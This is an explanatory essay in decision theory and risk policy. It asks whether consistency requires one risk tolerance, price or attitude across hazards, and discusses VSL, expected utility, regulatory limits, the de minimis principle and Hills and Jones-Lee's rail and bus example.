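# Does Rationality Require a Single Risk Tolerance Across All Hazards?

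## What would it mean to have one risk tolerance for every hazard?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a person, company or government will accept in exchange for some benefit. It varies widely between hazards, which are sources of possible harm such as driving, reactors or AI systems. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that crashes killed 36,640 people on American roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026), yet most Americans still drive. Reactors, pesticides and aircraft pose much smaller chances of death but draw protest and strict regulation. Economists, risk analysts and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this pattern is a mistake. Those who think so usually call it inconsistent.

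Suppose a woman drives to work every day in a country where road crashes kill about 1 person in 9,300 each year. She also campaigns against a reactor near her town, which engineers expect to add 1 in 1,000,000 to her yearly chance of dying. Her neighbour tells her that she makes no sense, because she accepts the larger risk and fights the smaller one. Deborah Hersman, then head of a US safety organisation, made the same complaint in the National Safety Council's *Knowledge is power*: "Americans worry about the wrong things". Her evidence was that motor vehicle crashes killed 865 times as many people as commercial plane crashes. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) begins *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* by asking whether officials overreact to nuclear power and chemical disasters while doing too little about cars, diet and smoking.

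The neighbour has not said what the commuter ought to hold constant, and there are at least three candidates.

The neighbour may want a uniform limit, meaning that the highest acceptable probability of death is the same for every hazard. If she accepts 1 in 10,000 a year on the road, she must then accept anything up to 1 in 10,000 a year from the reactor. This conclusion requires more than an ordinary limit, because a hazard can be within the limit and still be a bad idea. The neighbour must also claim that no objection counts against a hazard below the limit.

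Having one risk tolerance could also mean having a uniform price, which is the same payment for an equal reduction in risk from any hazard. Someone who would pay 10 dollars to cut her chance of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000 must then pay exactly 10 dollars for the same reduction in her chance of dying in a reactor accident.

The last candidate is a uniform attitude toward risk, which means a person must be equally willing to risk worse outcomes for better ones in every domain. Suppose that numbers measure how much each outcome matters to her, and that with money at stake she would take a sure 3 over an even chance of 10 or 0. Then she must make the same choice when her health or her town is at stake.

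### Measuring the chance and the price

A probability of death means little without the period or activity it covers. The 36,640 road deaths, spread over about 340 million people, give an annual risk of 1 in 9,300. NHTSA also reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about 1 in 9 million for a ten-mile trip. The count includes pedestrians and passengers, so it only approximates the driver's own risk. For lifetime risk, the National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* divides the one-year odds by life expectancy, 79.0 years for an American born in 2024, and gets 1 in 101. The same calculation with NHTSA's own 2024 count gives closer to 1 in 110, probably in part because NHTSA excludes deaths more than 30 days after the crash.

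So the same activity carries a risk of 1 in 9 million, 1 in 9,300 or roughly 1 in 100, depending on the unit. The commute easily meets a limit of 1 in a million per trip, but ordinary exposure to traffic exceeds a limit of 1 in a million per year by about a hundred times. A uniform limit therefore requires choosing a unit first, and that choice can decide which hazards pass. The figures are also averages, and a given person's risk depends on where she lives, how much she drives and what work she does.

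The micromort, introduced by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, is a convenient unit for small risks of immediate death. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The average American takes on about 108 micromorts a year from road traffic. A ten-mile drive adds about a tenth of a micromort, and a parachute jump adds about 8. The unit suits accidents better than slow harms such as air pollution, which shorten a life without ending it on a particular day.

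The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. If 100,000 people each pay 10 dollars to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is 10 ÷ (1/100,000), or 1 million dollars. Together they pay 1 million dollars and can expect one fewer death. At that VSL, a micromort costs one dollar. British sources call the same quantity the value of preventing a fatality. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025, or 14.20 dollars per micromort.

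The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has proposed dropping it. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the figure describes payments for tiny reductions in risk spread over many people, not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. An agency can also use a VSL without applying the same figure to every hazard. Guidance from EPA (2024) says that the ideal figure would reflect the type of risk and the people who face it, but that analysts use existing estimates because producing new ones for every policy would take too much time and money. The EPA's use of a common figure across hazards is therefore at least partly a matter of convenience.

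Applying one price per micromort to every hazard can lead to different decisions from applying one risk limit. Suppose the commuter will pay up to one dollar to avoid a micromort from any hazard. A safer car would spare her 20 micromorts a year for an extra 60 dollars a year, or 3 dollars each, so she declines. Better reactor shielding would spare her half a micromort for 20 cents, or 40 cents each, so she wants it. She ends up with about a hundred micromorts from the road and half of one from the reactor. A uniform limit high enough to allow the road risk would also have allowed the reactor risk without the shielding, so it would not have affected her decision about the reactor. Economists who defend a uniform price because it saves the most lives for a given budget are therefore defending unequal risks.

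### Expected utility and caution

The uniform attitude concerns how a person combines chances with stakes, and the standard account of that is expected utility. Take each possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an option with three possible outcomes is worth

p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃),

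where p gives probabilities and u gives values. An even chance of 10 or nothing comes to 5. A person who would swap it for a sure 3 is cautious, or risk-averse.

A person's caution about a gamble can come from how she values the outcomes or from how she treats risk itself. Someone who thinks a ticket with an even chance of 100 euros is worth only 30 euros may simply find that the first 30 euros matter as much to her as the next 70. Her caution then comes from how she values money, and it implies nothing about her attitude to the risks of nuclear reactors. Or she may value each euro equally but dislike the gamble. Some decision theories represent this with a risk function, which reweights the probabilities. If she gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.3, the ticket is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 euros to her. A uniform attitude to risk, in the interesting sense, requires the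 same risk function for money, health and everything else.

Orthodox expected utility theory excludes this second kind of caution. Its theorists usually construct the values from a person's choices among gambles, so if she is indifferent between a sure 3 and an even chance of the prize, they conclude that the prize is worth 6 to her. The uniform attitude is a separate requirement only if we can tell how much outcomes matter to her without relying on the gambles she accepts.

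Caution is also different from pessimism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A pessimist assigns higher probabilities to bad outcomes than the evidence best supports, while a cautious person may agree with everyone else about the probabilities and still avoid the worst cases. If the commuter disbelieves the engineers' 1 in 1,000,000, she and her neighbour disagree about how risky reactors are, and her tolerance for risk may be the same for every hazard.

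### What it takes to be incoherent

Decision theory ordinarily takes a person's values as given and is about how best to pursue them. Its requirements are coherence norms, which govern how her preferences fit together but leave open what she should want. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. Telling her that radiation is a silly thing to dread may be a good criticism, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting rather than about coherence, and it needs an argument about radiation.

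The usual evidence of incoherence is a dominated choice, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Suppose the commuter would pay 50 dollars to be rid of one micromort of reactor risk and would accept 5 dollars to take on one extra micromort of road risk. If a trader offers her both deals, she will take them and end up 45 dollars poorer with the same chance of dying. If money and the chance of dying are all she cares about, her choice is dominated by declining both deals.

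If she also cares about how she might die, then in the same trades she has paid 45 dollars to exchange a risk of a death she dreads for a risk of one she minds less, much as someone might pay extra for a window seat. Which description is correct depends on what she values, so the arithmetic cannot settle it. Most arguments over the uniform price come down to this question.

A money pump leads to the same kind of trouble through a series of trades, each acceptable to the person when it is offered, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prefers living by a motorway to living by a reactor, a chemical works to a motorway, and a reactor to a chemical works. She starts by the reactor. She pays 100 dollars to move to the motorway, another 100 to move to the chemical works, and a third 100 to move back to the reactor, where she is 300 dollars poorer than when she began. Philosophers dispute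 how much this proves, because a person who foresees the whole series can refuse the first trade. Defenders of the argument have responded with more elaborate pumps, designed to work on people who plan ahead. But the cycle in her preferences is at least a recognisable fault, and people can identify it whether or not they share her tastes.

The commuter in the neighbour's complaint prefers driving to not driving, and no reactor to a reactor. No trader can build a money pump from these two preferences, because they have no option in common and so cannot form a cycle. In *Fallacies of risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls the neighbour's reasoning the sheer size fallacy. Curry (2013) published excerpts that set out the argument: X is accepted, Y is a smaller risk than X, so Y should be accepted. Hansson replies that driving and the reactor are not alternatives in one decision.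 In his view, a person accepts a whole package, made up of the risk, its benefits and whatever else bears on the choice, so she may accept a large risk in one package and reject a small risk in another.

I would not call every such comparison a fallacy. A neighbour who makes one can add the missing premise, for instance that the two packages bring her equal benefits and differ in nothing else she cares about. Then her choices do conflict. But the argument depends on that premise, and the two probabilities do not support it.

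### One person and a government

Unlike the woman considered so far, a government chooses for millions of people who disagree, and its preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three citizens rank three safety programmes. Anna ranks roads first, then reactors, then hospitals. Ben ranks reactors first, then hospitals, then roads. Carla ranks hospitals first, then roads, then reactors. Two of the three prefer roads to reactors, two prefer reactors to hospitals, and two prefer hospitals to roads. A government that follows the majority on each pair therefore has the kind of cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits.

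In one respect, governments have more reason than individuals to apply a single rule, because chance evens out over large numbers. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory safety belts and 400 without. At that scale, minimising expected deaths will reliably mean fewer actual deaths, and it becomes more reliable as a government brings more decisions under the rule. The government still has to decide which decisions belong together. Hansson notes that protecting workers from radiation may get one priority when officials group it with other radiation problems and another when they group it with other workplace dangers, though both groupings are internally consistent.

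Hansson is blunter in an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000). He lists among the myths the idea that every sector of society should decide on risk reduction by the same standards, and calls it a "technocratic dream". He argues that traffic safety is bound up with town planning, and mammography with the organisation of preventive medicine, so a single calculation for every sector would ignore concerns that matter in each. This is a good reason to expect different sectors to reach different answers, but a weaker defence of a government that spends far more per death averted in one sector than in another and cannot name such a concern to explain the difference.

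Governments also impose risks on other people, while individuals often only take risks themselves. Hansson's hardest case is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of being killed. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so minimising them means sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man. The commuter doesn't face this problem when she decides how much to drive and considers only her own safety, because she bears all the risk she is counting.

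## Should the acceptable probability of death be the same everywhere?

One way to test the uniform limit is to use expected utility. On this approach, the highest probability of death a person should accept from an option depends on what the option offers her.

Suppose an option brings a benefit worth b if all goes well and a loss worth L if it does not, while declining it is worth 0. Let p be the probability of the loss. The option's expected utility is

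(1 − p)·b − p·L,

which is greater than 0 exactly when

p < b/(b + L).

So she has a separate limit for each option. When the loss is death and the benefit is ordinary, L is so much larger than b that the limit is very close to b/L. Doubling the benefit then roughly doubles the probability of death worth accepting.

Suppose she values her life at L = 1,000,000. A drug that would end her crippling migraines is worth 1,000 to her, so the highest probability of death she should accept from it is about 1 in 1,000. A dye that makes her food look brighter is worth 10, so her limit for the dye is about 1 in 100,000. If the drug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her and the dye a 1 in 20,000 chance, the drug has an expected utility of about 900 and the dye about −40. She should take the drug and refuse the dye, even though the dye is half as likely to kill her. She has used the same value for her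 life and the same attitude to risk in both decisions.

Her limit for the drug also depends on what other drugs are available. Suppose a new drug works slightly less well, with a benefit worth 950, but has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing her. Its expected utility is about 949, so the old drug's expected utility must now exceed 949 instead of 0. That requires a probability of death below (1,000 − 949)/(1,000 + 1,000,000), or about 1 in 19,600. The old drug's risk of 1 in 10,000 was well below her limit before, but is now about twice her limit.

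Expected utility does not require someone who accepts a tiny risk of death for a small sum to accept a large risk for a proportionally larger sum. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff imagines a game of Russian roulette with a gun of adjustable size. Someone who would accept a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of death for one pound would, if her price rose in step with the risk, accept an even chance of death for a million pounds. Wolff finds it hard to call her irrational for refusing. In the formula, when p is one half, b must be as large as L, so the money must matter to her as much as her life does. If one pound was only just enough for the tiny risk, she now needs a sum that matters about two million times as much to her as that pound did. Extra pounds usually matter less the more a person has, so there may be no such sum.

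She could also hold that death is infinitely bad, which would make her limit 0 for every hazard. This is the only case where expected utility produces a uniform limit for risks of death. But she could then never cross a road to buy a newspaper, because crossing carries some risk of death.

### Choosing among options

This arithmetic shows what is wrong with the sheer size fallacy that Hansson described, which compares the two values of p but leaves out the two values of b. One of Hansson's examples, in the passages that Curry published, is the claim that people must accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning. Someone deciding about a pesticide learns more by comparing it with other pesticides, or with ways of farming without one.

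The lightning example also shows that people live with some risks they have not accepted. They have no choice about these risks, so the size of the risks is not evidence of what they would tolerate if they did.

Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues similarly rejected the search for a single level of acceptable risk in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that people accept options, and that risk is only one of an option's consequences. The best option need not be the safest, and its risk is acceptable only in that setting. That risk may stop being acceptable when someone invents an alternative, finds new evidence or comes to care about different things.

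Comparing unrelated risks can still help people understand how large a risk is. Someone who hears that a chemical carries a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 may have no feeling for the number. Comparing it with her yearly risk of dying on the road can correct a mistaken belief about its size, but doesn't show how much the chemical is worth to her.

### Reading a limit off behaviour

Before either of these works appeared, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records. His paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) plotted deaths per hour of exposure against the estimated yearly benefit per person in dollars for activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He assumed that society had reached a rough balance between danger and benefit by trial and error, and that this balance would last long enough to guide decisions about new technology.

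*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes three conclusions that Starr drew. The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about eight. And people seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. These conclusions don't support a uniform limit, since on Starr's account the acceptable risk depends on the benefit and on whether people choose the activity.

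Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's own data and got different results. Part of his evidence for the third power came from miners, whose pay rose with the accident rate in their kind of mining. But miners would earn something even for perfectly safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted about 2 dollars an hour for this basic pay, the rest rose roughly in proportion to the risk. That is the pattern b/L predicts for small risks, but the support is weak. Larger coal mines paid more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages.

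Otway and Cohen found that the best fit to Starr's points for voluntary activities was a power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary activities Starr had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no estimate of its benefit. Without that point, the best fit was roughly a sixth power. The voluntary and involuntary curves then crossed, so the ratio of 1,000 between them no longer held across the range. Otway and Cohen also showed that the results depended heavily on the estimates of benefit. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about 1,000 dollars per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about 100.

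Otway and Cohen recognised that these new exponents are no more reliable than Starr's, since moving a single data point would change them. They argued that the records cannot settle the question, and noted that Starr had given careful warnings that later users often dropped.

Better data would not remove every difficulty. Wolff points out that a person may buy a dangerous product because she believes it is safe, so her purchase does not show what risk she would knowingly accept. Or she may buy the safer of two cars because she likes its image. Under the formula, a person also takes an option whenever its risk is below her limit, so the risk she runs may be far smaller than the largest she would accept. A commuter who faces a 1 in 9,300 chance of death each year might still drive if the chance were 1 in 2,000.

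### The numbers regulators use

Regulators do set numerical limits, and most of them look like rules about probability alone. The best-known British limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE first published its document on the tolerability of nuclear risks in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his report on a proposed reactor. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, the 1992 version sorted risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to hazards in general. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the middle are tolerable if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and those at the bottom are "broadly acceptable".

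The table lists HSE's boundaries alongside American standards from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Regulator | What the number covers | Limit or target | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 | Per year |
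| HSE | Boundary of the "broadly acceptable" region | 1 in 1,000,000 | Per year |
| EPA | Cancer from hazardous air pollutants | About 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and 1 in 1,000,000 for as many people as possible | Per lifetime |
| NRC | Death of people living near a reactor | 0.1 per cent of their risk from other accidents, and 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from other causes | Per year |
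| FAA | Each kind of catastrophic equipment failure in an airliner | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Per flight hour |

The same number in this table can represent very different risks. HSE's public limit and EPA's figure are both 1 in 10,000, but HSE's is per year and EPA's is per lifetime, for which it assumes 70 years of exposure. Spread evenly over those years, EPA's figure is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is 70 times stricter than HSE's. The gap is larger for deaths, because EPA counts everyone who gets cancer, including those who survive.

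The aviation target looks much stricter than all the others partly because it covers only one hour and one kind of failure. The FAA's guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible kinds of catastrophic equipment failure. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour, the total is 1 in 10,000,000 per flight hour. If any such failure kills everyone on board, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 from equipment failure, and a pilot who flies 800 hours faces 1 in 12,500. The pilot's risk is about one-twelfth of HSE's limit for workers, but it excludes weather and human error, which the target does not cover.

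The NRC defines its goals as fractions of other risks, so converting them to probabilities requires death rates. At American death rates from the 1980s, when the NRC adopted the goals, they come to about 1 in 2,000,000 a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. If deaths from other accidents fell by half, the accident goal would become twice as strict, even if the reactor and the value of its electricity stayed the same.

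Some conversions also depend on science that later changes. Radiation limits are in millisieverts, a unit of dose, because inspectors can measure a dose but not a probability of cancer. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* describes how Britain arrived at its 1985 limit for workers of 50 millisieverts a year. Estimates from 1977 implied that a worker who received this dose had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying from the resulting cancer, which was below the acceptable limit of 1 in 1,000. Estimates from 1990 put the chance from the same dose at about 1 in 500, and Britain eventually cut the dose limit to 20 millisieverts, although the acceptable probability had not changed.

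HSE treats its numbers as guidelines rather than a full account of what is acceptable, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), both less than a tenth of the workers' limit. Gas accidents show that a risk can be too high even below the lowest boundary. They killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in the late 1990s, yet HSE increased enforcement because safety checks were cheap and some landlords were unfairly skipping them, leaving their tenants, often young people, in greater danger than average.

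### What counts as one hazard?

The effect of any fixed limit also depends on what the regulator counts as one hazard. Suppose the public limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for each hazard. Ten plants near a town each give a resident a 1 in 11,000 chance of death a year, so all ten pass. Together they give her a chance of about 1 in 1,100, roughly nine times the limit. A single large plant with a risk of 1 in 1,100 fails, although it is as dangerous to her as the ten combined. Its owner could pass by registering the plant as ten facilities, without making anyone safer.

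*Note on Starr's analysis*, an archived comment on Starr's paper, raises the same difficulty about activities, such as whether to "lump all knives" together. Surgeons' knives and hunters' knives have different risks and benefits, so an average over both describes neither. The same choice arises with limits for AI systems, which could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. The FAA made the choice explicitly when it divided an allowance for the whole aircraft among 100 kinds of failure, though 100 was a rough assumption.

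A natural repair, limiting each person's total risk, would make a plant's acceptability depend on what else is nearby. A regulator could refuse a very safe plant because a resident had already reached her limit. The regulator must also decide which risks count toward the total. The average American's yearly risk of dying in road traffic, 1 in 9,300, is already above 1 in 10,000. If driving counts, the average American exceeds a 1 in 10,000 limit before any other risk is added. If it doesn't, the regulator needs a reason to exclude it, such as that drivers choose to drive, and that reason depends on more than the size of the risk.

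Some regulators and risk analysts use a *de minimis* principle, which lets them ignore any risk below some threshold, often around 1 in 1,000,000. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of rational choice. They first show that the threshold would have to vary with the number of people at risk. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people, even a lifetime chance of death of 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 for each person would mean about 100 million deaths.

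The principle then leads to a dilemma. Suppose a new chemical gives each person who uses it a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, and 500 towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to allow it. Each town has about a 1 per cent chance of losing a resident, which its council may reasonably think too small to discuss. If all 500 councils apply the principle locally and ignore the risk, 5 million people use the chemical, about five will probably die, and the chance of at least one death is over 99 per cent.

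Applying the principle to the whole population avoids this result but loses the simplicity that made it attractive. The sum is easy for one chemical, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the regulator must also consider future generations and the other chemicals that officials will approve, since a hundred individually negligible approvals may not be negligible together. Nobody can do that calculation completely, and anyone who could would not need the principle as a shortcut.

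They also object to ignoring small risks altogether, using the example of two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could, very rarely, cause cancer in a child with an unusual condition. An analyst who ignores this risk because it is below the threshold must rank the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is at least as good whatever happens and better if such a child comes to play, so ranking them equally violates state-wise dominance. This objection seems decisive against a threshold below which risks are ignored entirely. It doesn't affect a rule that merely lets officials spend less time on small risks. HSE's approach is closer to the second kind of rule, because operators must still take reasonably practicable precautions in its broadly acceptable region.

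Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may consider a large risk of side effects carefully and accept it because the medicine is worth it. An analyst who ignores a risk excludes it before weighing the options.

Philosophers and risk analysts have tried to rescue the de minimis principle. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, whatever their probability. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is extremely improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win and its winning needs no special explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this version, aimed mainly at its continued use of a threshold. The risk analysts Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful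 in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. The practical defence is more promising, since it can succeed even if the threshold has no place in an ideal theory.

### Why have limits at all?

Expected utility, as used above, concerns one person who receives both the benefit and the risk. But a factory may bring large benefits to its customers while its neighbours bear the danger. If an official sets b to everyone's total benefit, the formula can justify almost any risk to one neighbour, provided there are enough customers. Partly for this reason, Hansson counts the weighing of total risks against total benefits among his myths of risk. The same problem troubled him about sending the repairman into the leaking factory.

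HSE's "equity-based criterion" limits individual risk on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE considers a risk above that limit unacceptable "whatever the benefits" if no one can reduce it, though it allows exceptional cases. This argument is about what people may do to others, so it gives no reason to apply the limit to a climber who risks only herself. It fits HSE's decision to set the public's limit ten times lower than the workers'. It also gives some reason to limit the total risk that others impose on a person, since ten small risks can endanger her as much as one large one.

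Limits are also easier to check than judgments about benefit. An inspector can compare a death rate or a radiation dose with a published number without deciding how much the product is worth. The company that wants to build a plant usually estimates the plant's benefits, and has a reason to estimate them generously. A rule that is wrong in a few cases may do better overall than case-by-case judgments that companies can influence.

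This advantage is smaller for very rare disasters, because their probabilities are also estimates. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a failure that just meets the FAA's target would happen about once every 20 years across the whole fleet, so accident records alone cannot confirm that a new aircraft complies. Its engineers have to show this by analysing the design, and they may underestimate the risk if they overlook a way the aircraft can fail. HSE warns of the opposite error in its own field, where regulators who apply strict limits may rely on unrealistic worst cases and so impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

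HSE uses limits only to rule out the highest individual risks. Below those limits, an operator must normally add a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Two plants that meet the limit can therefore have very different risks if precautions are cheap at one and expensive at the other.

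## Should the same price be paid for every life saved?

HSE's cost test raises the question of whether the price of safety should be the same everywhere. The case for a uniform price is much stronger than the case for a uniform limit, and its simplest version concerns one person spending her own money.

### One person's price

Suppose the commuter's utility is u(w) if she is alive with wealth w and 0 if she is dead. Let p be her chance of dying this year from all hazards combined. Her expected utility is (1 − p)·u(w).

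Someone now offers to cut p by a tiny amount e if she pays x. The most she should pay is the sum that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

(1 − p + e)·u(w − x) = (1 − p)·u(w).

Because x is small, u(w − x) is very nearly u(w) − x·u′(w), where u′(w) is what one more dollar is worth to her. Substituting this and ignoring the product of e and x gives

x/e = u(w) / ((1 − p)·u′(w)).

This ratio is her VSL. The numerator is what she would lose by dying, and the denominator is the value of a dollar to her multiplied by her chance of living to spend it. The formula has no term for the type of hazard, because a micromort from the road adds as much to p as a micromort from the reactor. Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, use a fuller version that also counts the value of the money she would leave to her heirs, but it has no term for the type of hazard either.

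If u(w) is the square root of w and she has 1 million dollars, then u(w)/u′(w) is 2w, so her VSL is 2 million dollars divided by (1 − p), and she should pay about 2 dollars to remove a micromort from any source. The commuter who would pay 50 dollars to remove a micromort of reactor risk, and accept 5 dollars to take on a micromort of road risk, cannot be following this formula.

The one small exception is that a reactor micromort is worth slightly less to her than a road micromort, because removing a reactor risk does her no good in a year when a car crash would have killed her anyway. The difference is about 1 part in 9,300, too small to notice.

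The derivation also assumes that all ways of dying are equally bad for a person, which many people would deny. But anyone who accepts both that assumption and expected utility theory has to accept a uniform price for her own small risks.

### Why the price rises with the total risk

The price depends on how likely a person already is to die. Someone with a 9 in 10 chance of dying this year has a value of a statistical life (VSL) ten times that of an equally rich person in no danger, because she will probably never spend the money she keeps. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Andersson and Treich note that it no longer holds once people can buy annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives.

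The same feature of the formula helps to put prices on Wolff's game of Russian roulette in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*. Suppose the player has 1 million pounds, faces no other danger, and values money by its square root as before. For a chance q of dying she needs a payment P that satisfies

(1 − q)·√(w + P) = √w, so P = w/(1 − q)² − w.

For the 1 in 2,000,000 chance, P is one pound. For Wolff's 1 in 20 chance, it is about 108,000 pounds, compared with 100,000 if P rose in strict proportion to the risk. For an even chance it is 3 million pounds, so she turns down Wolff's million and still maximises expected utility in every case.

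When a risk is large, the price a person would pay to avoid it also differs from the price she would demand to accept it. The same player would pay at most 750,000 pounds, all the money she has, to escape the even chance of death if she already faced it. For the 1 in 2,000,000 chance, the two prices are both about one pound, which is why economists define the value of a statistical life (VSL) for very small changes in risk.

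Wolff concludes that a regulator who respects people's attitudes may need to use low values for tiny probabilities of death and high values when death is almost certain. He suggests that this may be why governments spend so freely on rescuing trapped miners. The formula supports a higher price for the miners but not different prices for ordinary hazards, because a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, HSE's limit for workers, raises a person's price by only 0.1 per cent.

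### Rail and buses

Another reason for a government to use one price is that it saves the most lives for the money. Elvik (2018), in *The Value of Life*, illustrates this with an invented example from the economists Hills and Jones-Lee (1983). A railway and a bus network carry the same amount of traffic. Without further spending, 10 people a year die on the railway, or 1.0 per million passenger-kilometres, and 40 die on the buses, or 4.0 per million. The table gives the yearly cost, in thousands, of reducing these deaths.

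| Rail deaths | Total cost | Cost per extra life | Bus deaths | Total cost | Cost per extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | | 40 | 0 | |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| 8 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 250 | 17 |
| 7 | 65 | 25 | 15 | 420 | 34 |
| 6 | 100 | 35 | 12 | 590 | 57 |
| 5 | 160 | 60 | 10 | 750 | 80 |
| 4 | 220 | 60 | 9 | 860 | 110 |
| 3 | 350 | 130 | 8 | 1,000 | 140 |

Suppose the government sets a common limit of 0.9 deaths per million passenger-kilometres. To meet it, the railway has to save one life at a cost of 15, and the buses have to save 31 at a cost of 860. Together they spend 875 to save 32 lives. The last life saved on the buses costs 110, while the railway could save another for 25 but has no reason to.

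Now suppose the government drops the limit and pays for any improvement that costs up to 60 per life. Deaths fall to 5 on the railway and 12 on the buses, which saves 33 lives for 750. (Saving one more life on the railway would cost exactly 60, so the government could equally well save 34 for 810.) Either way, it spends less and saves more people than under the common limit.

Hills and Jones-Lee also consider unequal prices. Since rail is four times as safe, the government might value safety there four times as highly, at 100 per life against 25 on the buses. Deaths would then fall to 4 on the railway and 20 on the buses, saving 26 lives for 470. According to the table, the government could save the same number for 435 by stopping at 9 deaths on the railway and 15 on the buses, or save 27 for 460 by stopping at 8 and 15.

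| Policy | Rail deaths | Bus deaths | Total cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit of 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 875 | 32 |
| Same price of 60 | 5 | 12 | 750 | 33 |
| Price of 100 for rail, 25 for buses | 4 | 20 | 470 | 26 |
| Same price of 100 | 4 | 10 | 970 | 36 |

The same reasoning applies with other numbers. Whenever saving the last life in one place costs more than saving the next life would in another, moving money from the first place to the second saves the same number of people for less money. The waste ends only when saving one more life costs the same everywhere, or as close to the same as the available measures allow.

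If lives and money are all that matter, the common limit and the unequal prices are therefore dominated choices. But a bus passenger may think it also matters that she has as good a claim to protection as anyone on a train. Under the common price of 60, her risk is 1.2 deaths per million passenger-kilometres, compared with 0.5 on the railway. The common limit makes the two risks equal, but each year one more person dies and the government spends 125,000 more.

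### When the passengers are not equally rich

The argument about one person and the argument about the budget both favour a uniform price, but they can conflict when different hazards threaten different people. A person's VSL rises with her wealth, because a richer person has more to lose by dying and misses each dollar less. Suppose bus passengers are poorer and would pay 30 for each life saved on the buses, while rail passengers would pay 90 for each life saved on the trains. A uniform price of 60 is then more than bus passengers want to pay and less than rail passengers want to pay.

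Who pays for the improvements matters. If the money comes from taxes that fall mainly on the rich, Wolff sees every reason to use an average figure for everyone. If it comes from fares, the bus passengers have to buy safety at 57 per life when they would rather keep the money. Wolff conjectures that some of them would occasionally dodge the fare, bringing their spending on safety back towards the level they prefer.

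Consistency can require one person to pay the same price for equal reductions in her own small risks, but it cannot by itself require a government to pay as much to save a rail passenger as a bus passenger. That also takes a moral premise, such as that every life counts equally. Most people accept this premise, and the budget argument depends on it.

### What governments have paid

In practice, the price paid per life saved has varied widely. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, used 35 studies of American health, safety and environmental programmes to calculate the cost per life saved for 57 policy choices. The median cost was 50,000 dollars at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), 64,000 at NHTSA, 2.6 million at the EPA and 12.1 million at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. In 13 of the 57 cases, the programme paid for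 itself even with no value placed on the lives saved.

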